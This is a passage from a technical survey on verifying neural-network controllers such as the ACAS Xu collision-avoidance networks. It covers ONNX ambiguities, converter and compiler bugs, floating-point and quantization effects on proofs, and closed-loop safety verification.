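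Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as every intermediate sum fits in the available bits. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that quantized image networks gave identical outputs on different ARM processors, even when the processors used different instructions. The outputs no longer match when Intel-type processors use an instruction called PMADDUBSW, which adds pairs of products in 16 bits and returns 32,767 for any larger sum. For example, two products of 255 × 127 add up to 64,770, but the instruction returns 32,767.

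*Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) found a similar pattern across several kinds of hardware. When two devices ran the same quantized model with the same integer routines, they agreed on all 1,000 test inputs, but with different routines they agreed on only 958 to 965.

Developers could take advantage of this by quantizing the network first, verifying the quantized version, and requiring the target to match it exactly. They would have to specify the integer routines as well as the weights and scales, because routines may also differ in how they round when converting results between layers. They would then need no margin for differences between the verified network and the target.

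### What ONNX leaves undefined

Valot and colleagues chose ONNX for the model description because most training frameworks support it, but they found it incomplete. It defines each operator mathematically, which roughly corresponds to SL0, although some definitions lack critical details. It records number formats but doesn't define what happens when a result is out of range, so it falls short of SL1.

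Manino and colleagues point out that the same ONNX file can give different results on different platforms because the format does not fix the order of operations. They avoid this by translating each network into C with onnx2c and treating the C code as the reference. However, a property known to hold for the original network may not hold for the C version.

ONNX also changes over time. By 2023 it had gone through 18 sets of operators, with 149 additions and 217 updates, so a model description has to name the version it uses. Jajal and colleagues found that larger updates did not clearly lead to more converter failures. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of networks, leaves the meaning of the network's operators open, so users have to define them for a particular version of ONNX before a property has a complete meaning.

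A file may also break the rules that ONNX does have. The ONNX project's security documentation warns that loading a model doesn't check it against the specification, so developers have to run a separate checker.

### A safety-related profile

A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) is trying to fill these gaps. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) mentions the creation of a group to propose an ONNX profile for aeronautics, and in January 2025 *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* still described work on a safety-related profile as "embryonic". According to Critical Software's *Dependable AI*, members now include Airbus, Thales, ONERA and the French research agency CEA. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn described the aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without diverging from the ONNX standard.

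The group's latest output includes *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of specifications and code for a subset of the operators, such as addition, matrix multiplication and convolution. The work on each operator has three stages:

1. A document describes the operator in words, in mathematical notation and with examples, and lists any restrictions on its inputs.
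2. Engineers write two versions in Why3, a language and tool for proving programs correct. The abstract version follows the mathematics, and the concrete one works with arrays as a C program would. A proof shows that the concrete version does what the abstract one specifies.
3. Why3 generates C code from the concrete version.

A second project covers whole graphs. Critical Software reports that the project's abstract version allows a graph to be executed in more than one way, and that the concrete version is proved to be deterministic and correct.

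This work could supply the precise definition that a proved code generator for networks would need. For now, Critical Software presents the code as a trusted reference against which developers can test faster implementations. The code may be less suitable for the aircraft itself. According to a presentation from HASLab, a Portuguese software research laboratory, the generated C code allocates heap memory dynamically, so developers would first have to replace it with fixed buffers.

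### Defects in converters and deep-learning compilers

Jajal and colleagues examined 200 resolved failures in the two main converters to ONNX, one for PyTorch and one for TensorFlow. The converter crashed in 56% of cases, but in 33% it produced a valid file that computed incorrect results. About three quarters of the failures arose in the step that replaces the framework's operators with ONNX ones.

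Those percentages describe reported failures, so they don't show how often a conversion goes wrong. To estimate that, the team converted existing models and randomly generated ones and compared their outputs before and after. The outputs differed for about 1% of the real models and 9% of the generated ones. Most of the generated models never ran after conversion, and about a quarter of those that did had a mismatch.

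But some of the mismatches may be harmless. The team counted any difference of 0.0000001 or more as a mismatch, and a single rounding error is about that large for outputs near 1. The helicopter models' C code would have failed this test, even though its error was only a tiny fraction of the error allowed.

Deep-learning compilers, which optimize a network for particular hardware, also make silent errors. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 296 high-priority problems that users reported to PyTorch over one year. In 57 of them (19%), the compiled model gave wrong outputs without warning. Five existing testing tools together could detect only about a third of the known silent errors. Many of these errors appear only with extreme values, unusual settings or operations that overwrite their own input.

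Researchers keep finding more bugs by generating random networks and comparing the results. *NNSmith* (2022) reports 72 bugs in several compilers and in PyTorch's exporter, of which 17 produced wrong results and the rest caused crashes. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis* (2026) reports another 25, 10 of which produced wrong results. These counts show that the tools still contain bugs, but not how likely a bug is to affect a particular controller.

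Optimization is the most common source of bugs in deep learning compilers. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes a two-week search that found 56 bugs in two compilers. Developers had confirmed 42, of which 33 were in optimizations. One optimization bug reported in *NNSmith* switched the order of a division and a multiplication. With whole numbers, 7 ÷ 2 × 2 gives 6 if the program divides first and drops the remainder, but 7 if it multiplies first.

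*OODTE* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) checks one such step in isolation by running a model before and after the ONNX Optimizer rewrites it and comparing the results. A developer can also skip the rewriting and generate plain loops directly from the exported file, but the resulting code runs somewhat slower.

A small controller has a further advantage, because most errors seem to depend on unusual combinations of operators. In the tests by Jajal and colleagues, 312 of the 320 generated models with mismatches contained an operator sequence that appeared in no correctly converted model. The converters' test suites contained hardly any of the sequences found in the failing models. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLU uses one of the most common sequences, so its developers are much less likely to encounter such an error than a team with a new architecture.

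## Whether proofs about a network survive machine arithmetic

A verifier may prove that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in a certain set of situations. But most verifiers prove this for a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the network on the aircraft rounds the result of every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, among the tools that assume real arithmetic. Rounding usually changes the network's outputs only slightly, but the proof is supposed to cover every input, including those where a slight change alters the advice.

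SoftSign, an S-shaped function that some networks use instead of ReLU, shows how a property can fail:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

Over the real numbers this function never decreases. Manino and colleagues give two inputs for which it does decrease in single precision.

| Input | Exact denominator | Rounded denominator | Exact result | Computed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
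| 15.00000286 | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93750001 | 0.93749994 |

Just above 16, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, and the second denominator falls exactly halfway between two of them. The standard rule for ties rounds it up here. The denominator then grows by a larger proportion than the numerator, so the result falls. A verifier that uses real arithmetic will correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, but the C program will still violate that property.

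### Bounds on the wrong network

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two meanings of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Many verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact output. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic makes the proof about real numbers more trustworthy, but the deployed network still rounds, so its outputs may fall outside the proven bounds.

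The earlier example of 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, whose exact value is 1, shows the difference. The verifier below uses single-precision interval arithmetic, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

| Order of operations | Verifier's interval | Device's result |
|---|---|---|
| (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 | 0 to 2 | 0 |

Both intervals contain the exact answer, so the verifier is theoretically sound in either order. But if the verifier uses the first order and the device uses the second, the verifier "proves" that the output is 1 when the device outputs 0.

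Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds always contain the device's output if the verifier follows the device's order of operations, precision and rounding rule. There is no such guarantee if the order is unknown. The order may also vary between runs, because a graphics processor that adds numbers in parallel can combine them differently each time. The same input then has several possible outputs, and a proof has to cover all of them.

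Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order of addition that gives the smallest result is NP-hard, which would make it hard to find the worst order and analyse only that one. They showed that two obvious candidates, decreasing order and decreasing order of absolute value, don't always give the smallest result. Linear bound propagation has the same weakness as interval arithmetic, since it reduces to interval arithmetic for a plain sum of constants.

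Networks can be built to behave differently in deployment from what a verifier has proved about them, and every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed some of these differences. Jia and Rinard had already shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that a verifier can declare an image classifier robust around an image although the deployed program classifies a nearby image differently. They tested five ways of computing the same network in PyTorch, each with its own pattern of rounding errors, and found false robustness claims for all five.

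### Rounding in ordinary networks

These results show that the guarantee can fail, but not how often it fails for a normally trained network. Murray's experiments give some idea. They used three image classifiers and a formally verified robustness certifier that computed in exact arithmetic.

False certificates turned up for all three classifiers, but only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. The classifiers' developers had evaluated them for changes between 0.141 and 0.3. At those sizes, Murray's search found no certified test image that the single-precision network classified differently after a change. Rounding errors were tiny, and most certificates had plenty of room to spare. (A search can't rule out false certificates that it failed to find.)

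Manino and colleagues found similar evidence while translating networks from the verification competition into C. For 206 of 208 properties known to fail, at least one known counterexample still worked on the C program, but for the other two, none did.

The gap is therefore probably small for an ordinary controller in single precision, and matters mainly where a proof succeeds by a very small margin. This is less reassuring if the weights come from a supplier the developer doesn't trust. The proof is also only likely to hold on the device, although the verifier's result appeared to guarantee that it would.

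Proving slightly more than necessary protects a robustness claim from rounding errors only if the extra margin is proved large enough to cover them. For example, a developer might verify a network for changes up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this approach because the rounding errors depend on the network, and nobody has shown that the extra 0.00001 is enough to cover them.

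### Following the device's order

The most direct reply to Szász and colleagues is to remove the uncertainty they describe. They regard a deterministic device as a great advantage, provided that the verifier accounts for every detail of the device's arithmetic.

Static C code on a single core performs the additions in a fixed order, especially with a certified compiler, which preserves that order. Dividing the network among several cores need not change it. ACETONE's schedule assigns each whole layer to one core, so the additions within a layer stay in the same order whichever core runs it. A faster matrix routine may add the products in blocks instead of from left to right, which is also fine as long as the order never varies and the verifier accounts for it.

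The verifier is the harder part, because the strongest tools gain much of their speed from graphics processors and general mathematical libraries, which set their own order of operations. To get a proof about the device, developers would need a version of the verifier that bounds every operation in the order of the C code and rounds outward each time. The proof would apply only to that implementation, so developers would have to run the verifier again if a new compiler setting or matrix routine changed the order.

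### Adding a proved margin for rounding

The alternative is a margin large enough for any order. A standard result in numerical analysis says that the computed sum of n products differs from the exact sum by at most

γ = (1 + u)^n − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values, in whatever order the computer adds them. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 in single precision. (The formula leaves out a minute extra error for numbers close to zero, and assumes that no result is too large for the format.)

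| Products in the sum | Single precision | 16-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (an ACAS Xu layer) | 0.0003% | 2.5% |
| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 0.018% | about 350% |

Errors then pass from layer to layer. If each layer at most doubles the error it receives and adds at most 0.001 of new error, the total is at most 0.001 after the first layer, 0.003 after the second and 0.007 after the third. Murray's recursion has this form, with each layer's growth factor and new error computed from its weights. The method also checks, one layer at a time, that no number can overflow.

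Murray added these bounds to Lipschitz certification, a quick method for proving robustness. A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the gap between the best score and another score can change as the input changes. If the gap is larger than L × ε, no input change of size ε can close it. For example, if L = 2 and ε = 0.2, a gap of 0.50 can shrink by at most 0.40, so the classification is safe in real arithmetic.

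A rounded network has no Lipschitz constant. Its output moves in small jumps, and two inputs that are almost identical can fall on either side of one. Murray therefore kept the constant for real arithmetic and subtracted a separate allowance for rounding at each end:

computed gap − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the difference between the computed and exact gaps at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε of the original. If E₁ is 0.03 and E₂ is 0.04, the example still passes with 0.03 to spare. If both are 0.06, the certifier cannot certify the example.

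The first estimate of E₁ and E₂ uses worst cases throughout, so it can be far too large. Before deployment, developers can also run the network in double precision and measure how much the single-precision results differ. Adding the proved bound on double precision's own rounding errors, which is negligible, gives a much tighter bound that is still valid. The table shows the share of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the certifier could prove robust.

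| Task | Real arithmetic | With worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Particle-physics data | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| Small photographs | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

Accounting for rounding errors weakens the results only slightly, except for the photographs. Rounding errors grow with the size of the inputs, and the photographs' inputs are about 207 times as large as the change Murray wanted to certify, compared with 35 times for the 62 classes of characters. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because both networks have the same architecture.

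As far as Murray knows, ERAN is the only other public tool that covers floating-point execution for networks of this size. It adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances build up quickly. With single-precision rounding included, ERAN kept 99.6% of its real-arithmetic result on the digits but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four image tasks. Murray's method, with measurements, kept between 77% and 99.9%. Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit floating point.

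Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but only for sums whose terms are added one after another. The extension to other orders relies on the textbook result. The certifier that produced the figures is a separate, unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Murray audited its new parts and checked that its real-arithmetic core reproduces the verified certifier's outputs.

Proving φ3 differs from certifying a classification around one input because φ3 covers a whole region of encounters, but the rounding bounds should carry over. A developer could compute an allowance for rounding error that holds throughout the region, then use an ordinary verifier to prove that some other advisory always beats "clear of conflict" by more than that allowance. ACAS Xu networks have short sums and only seven layers of weights, so the allowance in single precision is likely to be small compared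 with typical differences between scores. The proof would fail where two scores are nearly tied, as it should, because rounding could change the advisory there.

### Verifying the C code itself

Using a margin is simple, but it leaves some otherwise provable properties unproved. Software verifiers are meant to avoid that loss by analysing the C program exactly as it runs, including the rounding in every operation. Engineers already use these tools to find bugs in ordinary programs or prove that there are none. The user specifies which inputs are allowed and adds an error statement that the program must never reach. The verifier then tries to prove that no allowed input leads to that statement.

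To test how well this works for networks, Manino and colleagues assembled NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. About half satisfy their specified property. The team established most of the right answers in advance, for example by building a network around a known answer or by testing a function on every possible single-precision input, but had to take some of the "safe" answers from ordinary network verifiers.

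Eight software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time for each program. On average, they gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs and an incorrect one for 3%.

| Verifier | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
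| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

Most of the incorrect verdicts were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't let a faulty program through. PeSCo's ten errors are more serious because it reported unsafe programs as safe.

Many of the verdicts are missing because the tools ran out of time or memory. The average tool solved 42% of the programs with a single network layer, which have at most ten inputs, but less than 10% in every category of complete networks. The networks in the two categories taken from the verification competition have between 64 and 512 units, and an ACAS Xu network has 300. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 programs in these two categories, and the other seven tools solved none. α,β-CROWN settles every ACAS Xu query in under two minutes, so treating rounding exactly currently takes much more time and memory.

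Mathematical functions are another obstacle. Many verifiers don't support C standard library functions such as the exponential and the square root, and the exact results of these functions vary between implementations of the library. Of the 912 programs, 180 call such functions. When the team supplied C code for them, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes, while CPAChecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts, most of them wrong. A controller like ACAS Xu largely avoids this obstacle because ReLU needs only a comparison, but verifiers still run short of time on it.

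The tools have improved, though unevenly. Manino and colleagues, who all work on ESBMC, ran its yearly versions from 2018 to 2026 on the benchmark. The 2022 and 2023 versions classified many more programs as safe than earlier ones had, often wrongly, because of a bug in one proof method. Nobody noticed the bug until the first version of NeuroCodeBench came out. Incorrect verdicts then fell from 295 to none in the 2024 version, which is the one in the table. The 2025 version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved only 114, with no errors.

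These figures don't support using a software verifier as the main evidence for a complete network. It may still be useful for smaller pieces of code, such as an activation function or the code that normalizes sensor readings. Manino and colleagues plan to adapt branch-and-bound and linear bounds, the methods behind the strongest network verifiers, to floating-point arithmetic.

### Replacing the numbers with integers

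Integer arithmetic gives the same sum in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Jia and Rinard point out that floating-point hardware can do the same if the values are restricted to a coarse enough grid. If every input to a layer and every weight is a multiple of 0.1, each exact sum is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the accumulated error is below 0.005, a computed value of 3.4200003 must represent 3.42, and the program can round it to that value so that the device and the verifier agree exactly.

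But the verifier now has to analyse a network that includes rounding by design. A ReLU has only two cases, while rounding a result to 8 bits gives up to 256 levels, and nearly every unit has such a rounding step. Straight-line bounds also fit the rounding function less well than they fit ReLU.

Verifying a quantized network may also be harder in principle than verifying one over the real numbers. For ReLU networks over the real numbers, the problem is NP-complete. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying a quantized network can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and most theorists believe it includes problems much harder than those in NP. The report also noted that the quantized networks existing methods could handle were much smaller than the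 real-valued ones.

That result, however, applies to properties that may refer to the individual bits of the outputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) showed that for linear properties, such as one score being higher than another, the problem stays in NP. The ACAS Xu properties are such comparisons, so in theory quantization makes them no harder to verify in the worst case. For properties about bits, the problem is no harder than PSPACE with fixed-point numbers or floating-point numbers with a limited exponent, but it may be harder with floating-point numbers in general. The type of network also matters. *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) showed that for networks that take graphs as input, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with linear constraints.

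The 2026 complexity paper still describes current network verifiers as working with idealized real numbers, and treats sound tools for quantized networks as future work. Meanwhile, developers can verify the real-valued network and add a bound on the quantization error, much as Murray does for rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route because its rounding error has a known limit. With 8-bit numbers, though, that limit may be so large that a verifier can prove little.

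A small controller can also be tested exhaustively if it first rounds each input to 8 bits. Five single-precision inputs have about 2^160 combinations, which nobody could test, but five 8-bit inputs have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million evaluations per second, a computer could run one ACAS Xu network on all of them in 13 days, using the same integer routines as the aircraft, and no verifier would be needed. The drawback is that rounding makes the inputs coarse, since 256 steps over a range of ten nautical miles are about 240 feet apart. Developers who accept that have more or less returned to the first view, because they are checking every entry of a table that the network computes.

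### One definition for running and proving

All these methods require the verifier's model of the network to match what the device computes. *TorchLean* tries to ensure this by defining the network once, as a graph of operators inside the theorem prover Lean. Lean can then interpret the graph over real numbers for mathematical proofs, over intervals to compute bounds, and over single-precision numbers to run it as a program. Because the graph stays the same, no export step can alter the network between the proof and the run.

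Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to its proof checker, so the checker can't verify claims about the results of calculations with them. TorchLean therefore includes a program that models single precision bit by bit, including infinities and both positive and negative zero. It proves that the program's basic operations return the exact result correctly rounded, provided that no overflow or invalid value occurs.

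Several parts remain outside the proofs:

- Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which are much faster than the team's model
- routines for graphics processors, including NVIDIA's libraries, which may add numbers in a varying order
- an external library that supplies bounds for functions such as the exponential
- the match between the single-precision model and the actual processor

Users have to trust or test these parts. Each one is at least an explicit assumption in the system, whereas in an ordinary toolchain it would be unstated.

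The proved model is very slow. In one experiment, the team refined a small neural controller together with a function meant to show that the controller is stable. One stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with the single-precision model, roughly 80,000 times as long. Developers could accept this delay for a few critical checks but not for routine work.

The proofs are also modest so far. TorchLean's own bounds confirmed 6 of 30 robustness queries about handwritten digits. An external tool found bounds that would settle 13, but Lean would have to check them before they counted as proved. Even the six confirmed results used Lean's fast built-in numbers, so they depend on one of the trusted parts listed above.

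For an aircraft, someone would still have to connect the Lean definition to the C code on board. A proved code generator like those discussed earlier could make that connection, and the single-precision model could supply its rounding rules.

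## Whether a verified network keeps the whole system safe

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error usually concerns a single decision. Property φ3 rules out "clear of conflict" in a head-on encounter, so the aircraft will turn. It doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough, goes in a useful direction, or continues a second later. Each advisory changes the aircraft's position, and the new position becomes part of the network's next input. To show that two aircraft never collide, engineers have to analyse many decisions of the closed loop, which is the controller together with the physical system it acts on.

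### How bounds widen from step to step

The usual method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. A tool bounds the network's outputs for that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the states one cycle later, and repeats. If no set overlaps an unsafe region, the system is safe for the time covered. But each set normally includes some states that can't occur, and the next step has to start from those too.

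Suppose a car is within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. In each cycle, the controller moves it back towards the centre by half its offset x, so the true offset halves. One tool bounds the correction separately from the offset. It adds a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 metres to an offset between −1 and 1, and gets a range of −1.5 to 1.5, because it ignores the fact that the correction always points towards the centre. A better tool records the correction as −0.5x, plus or minus 0.05 metres to allow for error in its approximation of the network.

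| Cycles | True largest offset | Better tool's bound | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.55 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 0.33 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 | 0.13 m | 0.21 m | 3.38 m |
| 10 | 0.001 m | 0.10 m | 57.7 m |

Controllers that choose between separate actions are harder still to verify. If ACAS Xu advises left in some states of a set and right in others, the tool has to follow both possibilities. Choosing one of five advisories each second allows up to 5^10, or about 9.8 million, sequences in ten seconds.

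### The ACAS Xu networks in closed loop

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) introduced a set of closed-loop ACAS Xu benchmarks in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*. They analysed selected encounters with two tools, NNV and nnenum, using star sets. A star set describes each state in it as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear limits on the weights. When the aircraft moves, the tools transform the centre and the directions but keep the weights, which preserves the relations between the variables. Each analysis covered only a small set of starting positions.

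Two members of that team then attempted a proof for all speeds and directions in the system's operating range. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, changed the problem in two ways. They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before giving it to the network, so that they could run the network on each grid cell and didn't need a network verifier. They also worked backwards from collisions:

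1. Divide all possible near mid-air collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation) into small pieces. With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 pieces.
2. For each piece, compute the set of states one second earlier. This step is exact, because the equations of motion are linear during a turn at a fixed rate.
3. Run the network on every grid cell in that set, and keep the cells where it gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
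4. Repeat from those cells until none are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where an encounter can begin.

If no piece leads back to a possible starting point, the rounded system is safe. Otherwise, the search produces such a starting point, and Bak and Tran replayed the encounter from there with the original network and no rounding. If the aircraft missed each other in the replay, Bak and Tran made the grid finer and repeated the search.

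The assumptions favoured the networks. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also happened with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four:

- A slow aircraft turns as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but can't get out of the way in time.
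- An aircraft is already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turn it back into that path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides although it is fast. The encounter begins 75 seconds before the two lose vertical separation.
- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second hits the aircraft after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the intruder's direction passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction but a very different input, and the advisory jumped from weak left to strong right.

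These networks compress an early research prototype of ACAS Xu, not the certified system, so the collisions are not evidence of a fault in the certified system. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear how many of the four collisions the original table would have allowed. A longer range might prevent the first. The second is more worrying because the aircraft would have been safe without any advice. Developers often judge a collision-avoidance system by whether it reduces total collisions, which it can do while causing a few new ones.

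Random simulation is a poor way to find such cases. Under the same assumptions, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the altitude difference shrinking. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, and the others averaged 0.07. In the collisions with a shrinking altitude difference, no aircraft was flying faster than 343 feet per second, far below the 964 in the third example.

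The method also proved, in about 32 minutes, that the rounded system has no collisions for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, so a developer would have to build the rounding into the controller, which would then behave like a large table. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran think standard techniques could close this gap.

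### Guarantees for a limited time

Bak and Tran's search has no time limit, because it stops only when no earlier states remain. Most closed-loop tools instead work forwards and prove safety for a fixed number of seconds. An annual competition compares these tools, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for four of them on 12 shared benchmarks. One of the four, CROWN-Reach, extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that the controller does what it should.

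| Benchmark | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance when the one in front brakes | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart on a spring stays within limits | 20 s | 9 s | 3 s | 66 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | 10 s, for a much smaller set of starting states |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
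| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Cart balances a pole | 10 s | 227 s, for a smaller set of starting states | No proof | No result |
| Spacecraft respects a speed limit while docking | 40 s | No proof | No result | 7 s, for a smaller set of starting states |

The longest period in any proof that covered the full set of starting states was 20 seconds. The pole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the bounds can widen 500 times in ten seconds. In the docking problem, simulated runs look stable, but CORA's bounds grow until they are useless. The speed limit there is also a nonlinear function of distance, which the tools handle badly. Changing how the network is trained may help. The developers trained the second robot network in the table on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, and CORA needed less than a hundredth of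 the time it took for the first.

No controller in the competition has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The returning tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

One benchmark uses networks for VerticalCAS, the simplified system for climbs and descents. The aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The tools proved that it does so at the slowest of four descent rates. With a moderate pilot response, they also proved it for the second slowest, and they found violations for the two fastest.

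Those violations are weak evidence against the networks. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second will be only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even with the strongest upward acceleration the benchmark allows. No advisory could prevent this. The aircraft are also at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so a violation isn't yet a near collision.

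### Guarantees for unlimited time

A cruise controller has to be safe however long the trip lasts, so a proof that covers only five seconds isn't enough. The alternative is to use an invariant, a condition that stays true after every cycle once it is true.

Suppose a robot is p metres from a wall and sets its speed v towards the wall once per second. If v never exceeds p, the robot can't pass the wall within that second, so p ≥ 0 still holds at the end and the same argument applies to every later second. A network that always sets v to p/2 takes the robot from 8 metres to 4, then 2, then 1, but never past the wall. Like the ACAS Xu properties, "v is at most p" concerns a single decision. A network that always satisfies it guarantees the robot's safety for all time, because the property comes from a proof about how the robot moves.

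Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It starts with a control envelope, which defines all the actions that are allowed in each state. Engineers prove in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind VeriPhy, that any controller that stays within the envelope is safe. ModelPlex then derives a formula that tests whether an action is allowed. A network verifier has to prove, for every state s,

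s satisfies the invariant ⟹ the action f(s) is allowed in s.

If VerSAILLE's check succeeds, the safety proof for the envelope carries over to the network f. VeriPhy checks each action during operation, but VerSAILLE checks every possible action in advance, so the machine doesn't need a fallback in case the network breaks the rule.

These formulas often contain squares, as the braking condition in Komendantskaya's example does, and most network verifiers don't accept them. A second method, Mosaic, therefore divides the problem into linear pieces for an ordinary verifier and uses exact reasoning where the linear approximation is inconclusive. On the vertical collision-avoidance system, Mosaic proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the regions with counterexamples in others. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer report that leading closed-loop tools could not provide guarantees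 for unlimited time because of approximation errors.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the envelope and its invariant. For cars and aircraft, engineers can often take them from published work, and tools can construct some automatically. The network also has to stay within the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that were rare in training.

### Keeping the unlimited guarantee with rounded numbers

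VerSAILLE's proof assumes exact arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, showed that some envelopes become unsafe with any error, however small. When the robot reaches the wall, the only speed the envelope allows is zero. If rounding turns this into 0.001 metres per second, the robot hits the wall. Stopping a centimetre earlier only postpones the collision, because the same error moves the robot a millimetre closer every second.

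The cruise-control envelope from the earlier paper had the same flaw. It allowed the car to get so close to the car ahead that only braking at exactly the maximum rate would prevent a crash. A network could satisfy the exact proof, and the car could still crash after a tiny error in the network's output. Teuber, who also worked on the earlier paper, and two coauthors revised the envelope and proved that the new version tolerates bounded errors.

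They define this tolerance as a game between two players, named by a convention in logic. Demon chooses the control actions and tries to keep the system safe, while Angel chooses the errors and the behaviour of the surroundings. An envelope is robust if Demon can always win. With the robot at the wall, Demon loses if the robot can only move forwards. If the robot can also reverse, and errors are at most 0.25 metres per second, Demon wins by commanding a velocity of −0.25 metres per second or less.

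Once the envelope is robust, the network verifier has to show that f(s) plus any error up to a limit δ is still allowed. The tool Daisy then generates fixed-point C++ code whose rounding error provably stays below δ. The safety argument therefore covers rounding error, which needs no separate test on sample inputs.

The table shows results for two cruise controllers and two networks from a vertical collision-avoidance system. The last column gives the running time on a reprogrammable chip, as calculated by the chip maker's design software.

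| Network | Verification, exact numbers | Verification with errors | Bits per number | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 31–32 | 567 |
| Cruise control, three accelerations | 59 s | 1 min | 29–32 | 579 |
| Collision avoidance after "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | Up to 42 | 655 |
| Collision avoidance after "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | Up to 42 | 656 |

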